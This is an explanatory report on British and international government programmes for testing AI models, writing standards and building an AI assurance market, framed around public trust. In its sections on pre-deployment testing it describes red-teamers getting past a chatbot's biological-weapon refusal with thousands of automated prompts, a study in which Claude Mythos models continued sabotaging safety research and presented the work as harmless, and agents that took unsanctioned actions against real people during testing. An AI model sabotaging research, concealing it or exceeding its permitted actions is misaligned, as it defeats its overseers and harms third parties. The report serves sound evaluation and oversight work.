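# Government AI safety and reliability programmes as a route to public trust in deployed AI systems

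## What the programmes promise and how they are meant to build trust

Since 2023 several governments have paid for programmes that test AI models, write standards for them and encourage independent checks on the products companies make with them. These programmes are meant to prevent harm and to make people willing to use AI, and Britain stated the second aim unusually plainly. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, are trained on very large amounts of data and can then be adapted to many tasks.

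In the press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government promised to develop the safety and reliability of AI models "both at a scientific and commercial level", to support trust in them and drive their adoption. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said this work would "ensure that the public and business have the trust they need" to adopt the technology.

Ministers planned to spend the £100 million on model infrastructure and public service procurement (what public bodies buy and the contract terms they set), in addition to about £900 million for computing power. They expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They modelled the new body on the Covid-19 vaccine taskforce and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. They also wanted "sovereign" national capability and faster growth, and said that wide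 adoption of AI could triple the growth rate of national productivity and that AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent over a decade. They offered no evidence that safer models would increase public trust.

In the same month, the government's AI Council, a committee of outside experts, published a similar plan, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023). The plan, which outlined most of the later British programme, called for a national capability with seven functions. The first was a "proving ground" for rigorous tests, before deployment, of what foundation models can do and where they fail. The second included standards and protocols for responsible AI. Two others were "smart procurement" to draw in private investment and the use of the public sector as an early customer, with guardrails.

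### The terms, with a hospital as the example

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge letters from patients' notes. The tool runs on a foundation model, in this case a large language model that a law firm might also use to search its contracts. The *deployed system* is everything the hospital uses: the model, its instructions, its link to patient records, the filters on what it may write, and the doctor who is supposed to read each letter before it goes out. The same model can be part of both a good system and a bad one.

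An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model or of a tool built on it. Testers might put 500 medical exam questions to the model, or they might run the whole tool on 500 old cases and count the letters that leave out an allergy. A good score on the first test does not guarantee a good score on the second. *Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation of a model by outsiders before its public release. It is a large part of the work of the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the Taskforce eventually became. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

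A *standard* is an agreed written specification of what to do or measure, usually voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. One example is EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI developers and deployers. British officials helped create it within the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, the minister Ian Murray said in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If an assessor examined the letter tool and formally stated that it met such a standard, that would be *certification*.

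In *accreditation*, another body checks the assessor. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) noted that people could already obtain certificates of competence in checking AI, but that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. *Conformity assessment* has legal force. It is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product, such as a pacemaker, meets legal requirements before it goes on sale.

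*AI assurance* is the umbrella term for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The hospital could do some of this itself by rereading a sample of letters every month. If a firm that neither built nor bought the tool does the checking, the hospital has *third-party assurance*. Communication is part of the definition because an audit does nothing for patients' confidence if they never hear about it.

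*Trust* is people's willingness to rely on something, and *trustworthiness* is whether it deserves that reliance. Either can exist without the other. Patients may accept letters from a tool that leaves out their allergies because the letters read well, and they may refuse a tool that makes fewer mistakes than a tired junior doctor. Lawrence and colleagues warned of the first problem in 2023, saying that convincingly human answers encourage false confidence in a model's results.

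### The theory as a chain of four links

Ministers have never published the theory as a sequence of steps, but their statements imply one:

1. Testing produces knowledge about models.
2. That knowledge becomes standards, and checks on products.
3. The public learns of the checks and believes them.
4. People and organisations then adopt AI.

The first link is the easiest to see. In May 2026, for example, UK AISI published results on the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can reliably complete. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reported to Parliament that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models had substantially exceeded the trend. A minister can use this to judge how fast the threat from hackers is growing. It is not much help to someone who wonders whether a hospital's letters are accurate, because it concerns the most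 a model can do, while the letter tool is a deployed system with a narrow job.

The second link therefore requires someone to turn laboratory methods into tests that an ordinary assessor can repeat on an ordinary product. In January 2026 the government gave the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, £10.5 million for this kind of task. The new Centre for AI Measurement will develop practical tools for finding and reducing AI risks, according to Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*.

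Ministers have said the least about the third link, which most needs explaining. Hardly anyone reads a test report. People hear about checks second-hand, from a quality mark, a news story or a doctor who vouches for the tool, and then have to believe the source. Officials recognised this in the roadmap, observing that who provides the assurance matters as much to the public as the process.

This link also contains a tension between openness and confidence. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four international guardrails for AI that Andy Burnham, now Prime Minister, proposed at the end of November 2026. One is that developers are open about the risks, and that governments and the public hear about them. Another is that the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. Honest testers will sometimes report risks that reduce that confidence. Narayan told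 Parliament that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI itself all reported incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. A public that heard about this and trusted AI less would be responding sensibly, and the chain would have worked properly up to the point where adoption fell.

The fourth link has survived a change of governing party and two changes of Prime Minister. At the launch of a consortium on AI assurance in June 2026, Narayan argued that people need to trust AI if the government wants them to enjoy its benefits (quoted in Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*). HM Treasury made a related case for its autumn Budget in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), arguing that managing the risks of AI would give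 investors and innovators the confidence to build in Britain and help drive adoption by businesses and public services.

A hospital's purchasing manager, a patient and a venture capitalist would each want different evidence, though, and the word "confidence" covers all of them. The purchasing manager can also adopt the letter tool because of a certificate that no patient ever hears about. Adoption then rises without the third link, and public trust plays no part.

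### Where procurement comes in

Standards are mostly voluntary, and suppliers can ignore voluntary checks unless doing so costs them money. Public buyers can impose that cost. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, requires suppliers to provide AI and security evidence before it buys and continues its security checks throughout the contract, according to Lilian Greenwood's answer to an MP's question (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Procurement is at the second link of the chain, where it gives suppliers a reason to submit to the checks.

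The hope is that the effect then spreads, because a company that has assembled its evidence for one department can show it to the next customer at little extra cost. The trade body techUK makes this argument about energy, water and transport operators in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. Most of these operators buy AI rather than build it, so the purchase is a natural point at which to check it, and evidence that several buyers can reuse saves money for buyers and suppliers. The state is also a very large adopter of AI, so its procurement affects the fourth link directly, whatever the public thinks.

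However, ministers justified the 2023 procurement money by saying it would "create opportunities for domestic innovation", not on safety grounds. A newer £100 million scheme, which opened its first competitions on 31 August 2026, has the same aim. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) explains that the scheme lets British start-ups bid for public research contracts, with payment upfront where appropriate, and removes the barriers that shut out firms without the turnover, cash reserves or track record of larger rivals. That may well be good industrial policy, but a track record is also evidence about reliability, and a buyer who sets it aside has to get that evidence some other way.

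### From one taskforce to several departments

In April 2023 the UK government planned for a single body to cover the science, commercial side and procurement of AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and by September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, focused on the most capable models and on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In November, around the AI summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The institute took over the testing, while the original jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and building British capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

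Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, narrowed the institute's purpose further when he renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The department kept its work on bias and on AI assurance, which Kyle described as the way to make sure that the whole economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

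This matters for the theory because much of what might put an ordinary patient off the letter tool, such as worse letters for people with foreign names, now lay outside the remit of the state's own testers. Kyle still justified their work by its effect on the public, who could "embrace the potential of AI" once the risks were under control. But the AI Security Institute states on its website that its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

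By May 2026 ministers were presenting the two halves as separate policies. In an exchange with MPs on Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*, Narayan listed three strands: capability inside government through UK AISI, a wider assurance sector, and regulation at the point of use. Two months later Burnham's new government abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), and the list of ministerial duties in the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* show where most of DSIT's responsibilities went.

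| Part of the work | Holder after July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing of advanced models (UK AISI) | Cabinet Office |
| AI strategy and adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI policy and adoption across the economy | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Sovereign AI, which backs British AI firms | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
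| AI assurance | Unstated, probably the business department |
| Buying of AI products | Each department for itself |

Neither document mentions assurance. The business department is most likely to be responsible for it, since it has AI policy and economy-wide adoption, and Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* says it also has AI regulation. The work has continued, and techUK's paper, published after the reorganisation, described delivery of the assurance roadmap as well under way.

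The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that abolishing DSIT risked a loss of focus, expertise and coordination, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. That analysis describes the result of the split as "centralisation without consolidation". The people who learn about models now probably work in a different department from the people who encourage checks on products. Narayan himself connects the two departments, as a minister in both. So does a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 one, which Lord Vallance chairs and which reports to the Prime Minister.

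UK AISI has begun to move from the first link towards the second. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that the October 2026 Budget gave it an additional £120 million to develop standards against the risks of AI. That is more than Sunak announced for the original Taskforce. Burnham has promised that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

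### Comparable bodies elsewhere

Most other governments with such programmes founded a testing body in 2024 or 2025, usually inside an existing agency or research institute.

- United States: CAISSI, a centre at the standards agency NIST, tests models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then went by the name CAISI.
- European Union: the European AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, while assessors that member states designate check some high-risk products.
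- Singapore: the Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the AI Verify testing framework in 2022, and a centre at Nanyang Technological University became the national AI Safety Institute in 2024.
- Japan: the government opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency.
- South Korea: an AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 at ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute.
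- Canada: the government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and in October 2026 it renewed a partnership with Britain on security standards, evaluation methods and possible staff exchanges, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* carries in full.
- Australia: the government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, for a start in early 2026.
- India: the electronics and IT ministry announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of research partners. National AI Governance Guidelines followed on 5 November 2025, and the government also funds university work on deepfake detection, privacy and cybersecurity, as the Press Information Bureau (2025) set out.

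## The case for government testing of foundation models

AI companies already test their own models before release, and they know those models far better than any official does. Anyone who wants taxpayers to fund a second set of tests has to explain what a government can add.

A company about to release a model has already spent the money and wants the revenue, and its managers decide how hard to look for faults and which ones to look for. Rishi Sunak told a New York Times reporter that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026). *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post by staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that an outside tester has more legitimacy partly because it can choose which risks to test for without a conflict of interest.

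Government testers do not sell models, but neither do some private testers, such as METR, a research non-profit that measures how well models work on their own. Private testers mostly lack secret knowledge, though. To judge whether a chatbot's answers would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which steps most people who try fail at, and who is trying now. Governments keep much of that knowledge classified. UK AISI has hired from British intelligence agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

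A government can also act on the results by warning businesses, briefing the security services or changing the law, and ministers answer to Parliament for what they do. However, UK AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star. This limits accountability, because MPs may have to question ministers about results that MPs have not seen.

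The other half of the case is economic. A good method for measuring what a model can do is a public good, because anyone can use it once it exists, including rivals who paid nothing to develop it. Each company therefore has a reason to spend less on such methods than the industry as a whole needs. Some companies and non-profits do publish tests, but the argument is that they will do too little of this work.

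The need to keep test questions secret strengthens the case for government testing. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, and if that text includes a test's questions and answers, a high score may only show that the model memorised them. Someone has to keep the questions hidden while giving every company the same test, and companies are unlikely to trust a competitor to do this.

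Governments have committed very different sums to this testing. The British institute is backed by £360 million of public money, while its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure covers several years, but the annual gap is still large.

### A pre-deployment test, step by step

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, AI companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had started testing by February 2024. No British law requires companies to take part. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model in September 2026.

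A test therefore begins with an agreement on access. UK AISI asks for the version of the model that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which has no training to refuse dangerous requests. The testers also want to be able to switch off the safety filters and to train the model further on particular tasks, because filters can fail and they want to know how the model would behave without them. They ask for the company's own test results and for regular conversations with its engineers.

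Secrecy applies to both the institute and the companies. The institute gives each company and each test a code name and limits access to named staff. It also wants companies to promise not to log its queries, because the logs would give them the test questions.

Next the testers choose what to look for. In 2024 they worked on four areas:

- misuse, above all for chemical and biological weapons and for hacking
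- effects on people and society, such as manipulation of beliefs
- autonomy, meaning whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that limit human oversight
- the strength of the safeguards themselves.

Government testers gave priority to the gravest harms and to subjects on which government has special expertise. Within each area they try to trace every step by which a model's capability could lead to harm, which they call *risk modelling*. If the concern is that a model could help an inexperienced criminal, the test questions should be ones an inexperienced person would ask, and testers may take them from recorded conversations.

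Government testers write the test plan, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they receive the model. This saves time when a launch is days away and makes it harder to change what they are testing after they see the results. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for similar reasons.

Testing starts with automated question sets. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but open questions reveal more, so experts write a marking guide for each one and a second language model does the marking. Staff check its marks against those of human experts. The process takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. It tests a wide range of abilities cheaply, but the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from it alone, because people don't normally use a chatbot by asking it hundreds of exam questions.

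If the automated results look worrying, people take over. In *red teaming*, specialists spend hours trying to get a model to do what it should not. They may work through the defined steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. The New York Times reporter watched four of them ask a chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it complied. The same team got past the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

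The most expensive test is an *uplift study*, which can take several weeks. Researchers give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how well each group does on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. This comes closest to answering the key question of whether the model makes people more dangerous than the internet already does.

To test autonomy and hacking, the testers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in software, called *scaffolding*, that gives it tools and lets it act, look at the result and try again. Many of the tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. A computer can score these puzzles by checking whether the agent found the text.

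The AI Security Institute runs the same tests on human volunteers and earlier models, because a score means little without a comparison. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) uses two years of these comparisons to show that models went from completing hacking tasks suited to someone with under a year's experience, in 2023, to completing tasks that typically need ten years or more. The comparison is only fair if testers put similar effort into each model. If a team spends three weeks getting the best results from a new model and three days on an old one, part of the measured progress will be due to the extra effort.

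The AI Security Institute reports its findings first to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team. The institute also shares findings with national security bodies and foreign counterparts, and makes some public. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives building trust as one reason for publishing. However, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* states, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model."

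### What UK AISI found in Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Puzzles test one skill at a time, so the institute had also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,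 against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

The simulated networks had no defenders or defensive software, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

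The first figures soon turned out to be too low. In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that Anthropic had released this stronger version to Project Glasswing, its programme for approved partners. The pre-deployment test had therefore measured a weaker version than the one those partners were using.

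The doubling rate that Narayan reported to Parliament describes growth in the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. The institute measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, then estimates the length at which a given model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The first rate means a little under a threefold increase in a year, and the second almost sixfold.

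Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a deliberately small computing allowance, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. There is good reason to distrust the exact numbers, because testers timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The direction of the trend is more certain. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that leaving out any single model kept the pre-Mythos figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and that METR's separate tests on software tasks gave 4.2 months.

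Ministers used the results at once. On 15 April, in *AI cyber threats*, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then security minister, told business leaders that Mythos was substantially more capable at hacking than any model the institute had assessed before, and asked them to discuss the threat at their next board meeting (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They presented the institute as the reason the government could have an "independently verified, robust assessment". This is the strongest evidence for state testing, because a government laboratory could examine a model that the public could not, and companies had official advice eight days after the announcement.

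The advice was to take the usual steps of installing updates, keeping backups and getting the basic security certificate. The ministers also cited the institute's finding imprecisely. They wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, while the institute's published estimate was 4.7 months and covered only the hacking tasks in its own test set.

In a separate set of tests in April, testers checked whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Companies increasingly use AI to help with this research, and a model that secretly undermined it could make its successors more dangerous. The testers put Mythos Preview and three other Claude models into 297 scenarios in which each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted.

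In a harder version, the testers gave each model a work history in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the project, and checked whether the model would continue the sabotage or correct it. Mythos Preview continued it in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. Mythos Preview considered sabotage in its private reasoning but presented its work as harmless in 65 percent of the cases where it continued the sabotage, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

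The AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that all the models, when asked, could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so the clean result on unprompted sabotage may reflect good behaviour under observation. The continuation result is harder to explain this way, since a model behaving well because it was observed would have stopped. UK AISI found that a later model, Mythos 5, was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that this finding appears in Anthropic's own system card, the technical document it published with the model.

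### How tests are supposed to become standards

Testing practices usually move slowly from the laboratory to a product like the hospital's letter tool. Evaluators learn what works, write it up as guidance, and see whether others can use it, and a standards body may later turn it into a formal standard. NIST's AI 800-2, a guide to automated testing, sets out preliminary best practices for developers, deployers and outside evaluators, and NIST expects better test reports to inform procurement as well. In October 2026, UK AISI published its view of the technical practices that leading developers most urgently need, shortly before Andy Burnham promised that the institute would produce international standards.

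NIST is also building the kind of neutral testing service that the public-good argument supports. In its AI Technology Evaluation, which opened on 27 July 2026, organisations volunteer unpublished data and a task to perform on it, and developers volunteer models. NIST runs each model on the data in a closed environment, so that the developer never sees the data, and posts the score on a public leaderboard with a measure of its uncertainty.

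Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the platform as a tool for safety analysis. Its first tasks, which concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, test competence more than safety. That could make the platform more useful to ordinary buyers than a test of hacking skill. An American hospital could, in principle, submit old patient notes and find out which model summarises them best.

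NIST's testing programme is still very small. It launched with three tests and results from one model, according to the agency's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), which sets a goal of hundreds. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a score on these tasks does not predict performance on new ones, and that publishing a score does not mean NIST endorses the product.

CAISI has taken a different approach to secret test questions by sharing the work with a company. Scale AI, which builds data sets and tests for AI developers, agreed to the partnership in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. The resulting test, DualChem, has 600 questions written by experts and reviewed by people with doctorate-level knowledge. Older tests used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could make a useful material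 or a dangerous one.

Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. The models answered correctly about half the time, and the best did so about 67 percent of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. More troubling were their safeguards. The models often rated the risk of a question differently from the experts, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not.

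A safety standard could use that finding, for instance by requiring models to refuse requests according to their risk. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company should build the tests while the government analyses the results and makes the policy decisions. He also said Scale could produce more tests in any field officials cared about, which would serve the company's commercial interests too.

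The newest guidance covers tests that go wrong. Government testers, too, can create the danger they are trying to measure. On 28 July 2026 UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had been running agents with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions.

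On 16 October NIST and two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for such events. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits or escape human oversight. If an attacker has tricked the agent into the action, the agencies count it as instructed. The practices follow an incident through five stages:

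- Prepare: give agents as little access as possible, and expect them to find any gap.
- Detect: monitor every layer of the system, and test the monitors.
- Respond: preserve the evidence and shut the agent down.
- Recover: restart only after checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident.
- Report: tell the people affected, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

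The guidance is voluntary, but Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects it to become the standard for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. She also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Guidance can gain force this way without any new law.

### Tools, grants and laboratories

The best evidence for the public-good argument is Inspect, the software toolkit that UK AISI uses for many of its own evaluations and released in May 2024 for anyone to use free of charge. Researchers can use it to set up and score repeatable tests with many steps, compare models and keep detailed records. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

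Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own system, saying Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect and contributes code in return, and other governments have adopted it. More than 240 people have contributed to the main program. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute added a guide to the infrastructure around the tests, such as safe places to run untrusted code. Every serious team had been building that infrastructure from scratch, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The theory predicts this duplication when nobody pays for shared tools.

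The institute also funds outside research. Its Systemic Safety Grants, which opened in October 2024, address problems that arise when AI is used in society, including deepfakes, misinformation, cyberattacks, and the sudden failure of AI systems in sectors such as finance. The first phase offered about 20 projects up to £200,000 each, using £4 million of an £8.5 million fund, according to *Government announces research programme to drive AI safety* (Horton, 2024). Peter Kyle justified the grants by citing the need for public trust and said they would help make AI systems "safe and trustworthy at the point of delivery".

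In April 2025, the AI Security Institute announced 20 winners of grants for research on AI systems in everyday use. A separate programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, had £27 million from several funders when it chose its first 60 projects in February 2026, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. That is about three times the size of the fund for everyday systems, although research on everyday systems is closer to what a patient or a purchasing manager would worry about.

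In 2026 the government announced up to £60 million for two new laboratories led by the University of Oxford and University College London, which will work with businesses and the public sector to make models more reliable, efficient and accessible. According to CIR Magazine's *Government launches new AI labs*, they must also cut the cost of developing models. Reliability is therefore one goal among several, and making models cheaper does not always require the same research as making them more reliable.

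### Comparing results across countries and languages

If every government tests models in its own way, a company may have to repeat much the same tests many times, and nobody can tell whether two scores are comparable. In November 2024, governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to work on this problem. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

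Singapore, Japan and Britain led a joint exercise that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented in Paris in February 2025. The exercise tested whether results change with the language of the test and how AI graders compare with human ones, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). It covered ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and five categories of harm, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The safeguards varied in strength between languages, and the AI graders did not always agree with the human ones. A safety result in English is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that answers in Telugu, and an inaccurate grader can hide the difference.

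Another exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity, which three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Because agent testing was so new, the participants focused on how to run the tests and did not try to rank models.

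In its Mythos work, UK AISI found that performance kept rising with the computing allowance, up to the largest it tried. This makes agents hard to compare, because two institutes that set different allowances could correctly report very different scores for the same model. One way to avoid this is to test together, as the British and American institutes did in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking.

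The network's first guidance, published the same month, deals with this problem for automated tests. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they choose a test. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) recommends attending to the settings under which the model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them, so that results are comparable. The intended readers include private evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

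Members have also published their own answers to open questions. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about their purpose and methods while withholding dangerous data and ways around the safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start from the decision that a test will inform and ask which results would change it. Singapore's institute addressed the question that matters most to the hospital, which is how to test a whole system when most existing methods test only the model. It recommended realistic test environments, data that resemble real use, and measures of how a system reached its result as well as the result itself.

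## The case for a commercial market in AI assurance

A state institute can test the few leading models that appear each year, but it cannot test every product that companies build on them. The British government has therefore encouraged a market in which companies pay private assessors to test those products.

The case for such a market starts with the fact that an AI tool's harms and benefits depend on how it is deployed as well as on the underlying model. If the hospital's letter tool leaves out an allergy, the model may have made the mistake. But the supplier may instead have told it to keep letters under a page, the link to patient records may have failed to fetch the allergy field, or a tired doctor may have signed the draft without reading it. Similarly, a tool that saves doctors time on one ward may save none on another where staff retype every letter. Testing the model alone would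 catch very little of this. The UK government acknowledged in its 2025 roadmap that UK AISI's work leaves this gap open.

Other industries already pay outsiders to check their work. Independent accountants audit companies' books, and laboratories test kettles and fire doors before shops sell them. Both charge fees, so their numbers can grow with demand without government funding. Private assessors can also specialise. Someone who has checked thirty clinical tools will know which parts of a patient record tend to be missing, while a government scientist who spends the year on biological weapons probably won't.

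There is also an economic argument, which *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) takes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons". When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims equally, so sellers of good products earn nothing extra. Suppose two firms sell letter tools to hospitals, and one has spent a year looking for allergies that its tool missed. Both advertise their tools as safe and responsible, so a hospital buys the cheaper one, and the careful firm gets no return on its year of work. An independent check would let that firm prove that its tool is safer and charge more for it.

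The careful firm could publish its own test results, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that documenting a product's weaknesses helps competitors, regulators and anyone who wants to sue, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids that risk. Investors can't easily tell the two firms apart. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

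### What an assessor checks

"Assurance" covers jobs that have little in common. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes British standards and sells certification, launched three assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. One helps makers of high-risk biometric systems prepare for the EU's conformity assessment, although BSI is not yet designated to issue the legal certificate. The other two apply to a much wider range of products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes the schemes alongside BSI's existing certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

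| Check | What the assessor examines | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How the whole organisation manages its AI | A certificate for the organisation |
| Performance testing of a language-model application | The outputs of the finished application | An evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement |
| Risk management assessment | How the maker identifies, controls and manages the risks of one product | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |

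For ISO/IEC 42001, the assessor examines things such as policies, responsibilities and how the organisation reviews its risks and corrects its mistakes. An assessor could certify the maker of the letter tool without reading any discharge letters. Good procedures probably lead to better tools, but a hospital would be wrong to treat the certificate as a judgement of the tool itself.

Performance testing comes much closer to measuring what a patient cares about. The assessor tests the application as the customer has built it, including the data, instructions, retrieval system and filters. For the letter tool, this could mean generating letters from a few hundred sets of notes and scoring them for correctness, consistency with the notes and quality of summary. The score would apply only to that version of the tool and those notes. If the supplier switched to a newer model a month later, the hospital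 would need a new test.

A risk management assessment examines what a supplier has done about the risks of one product. BSI bases its assessment on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk. An assessor would look at, for example, whether the supplier listed missing allergies as a risk, added a control such as an automatic comparison with the allergy record, and kept checking that the control worked.

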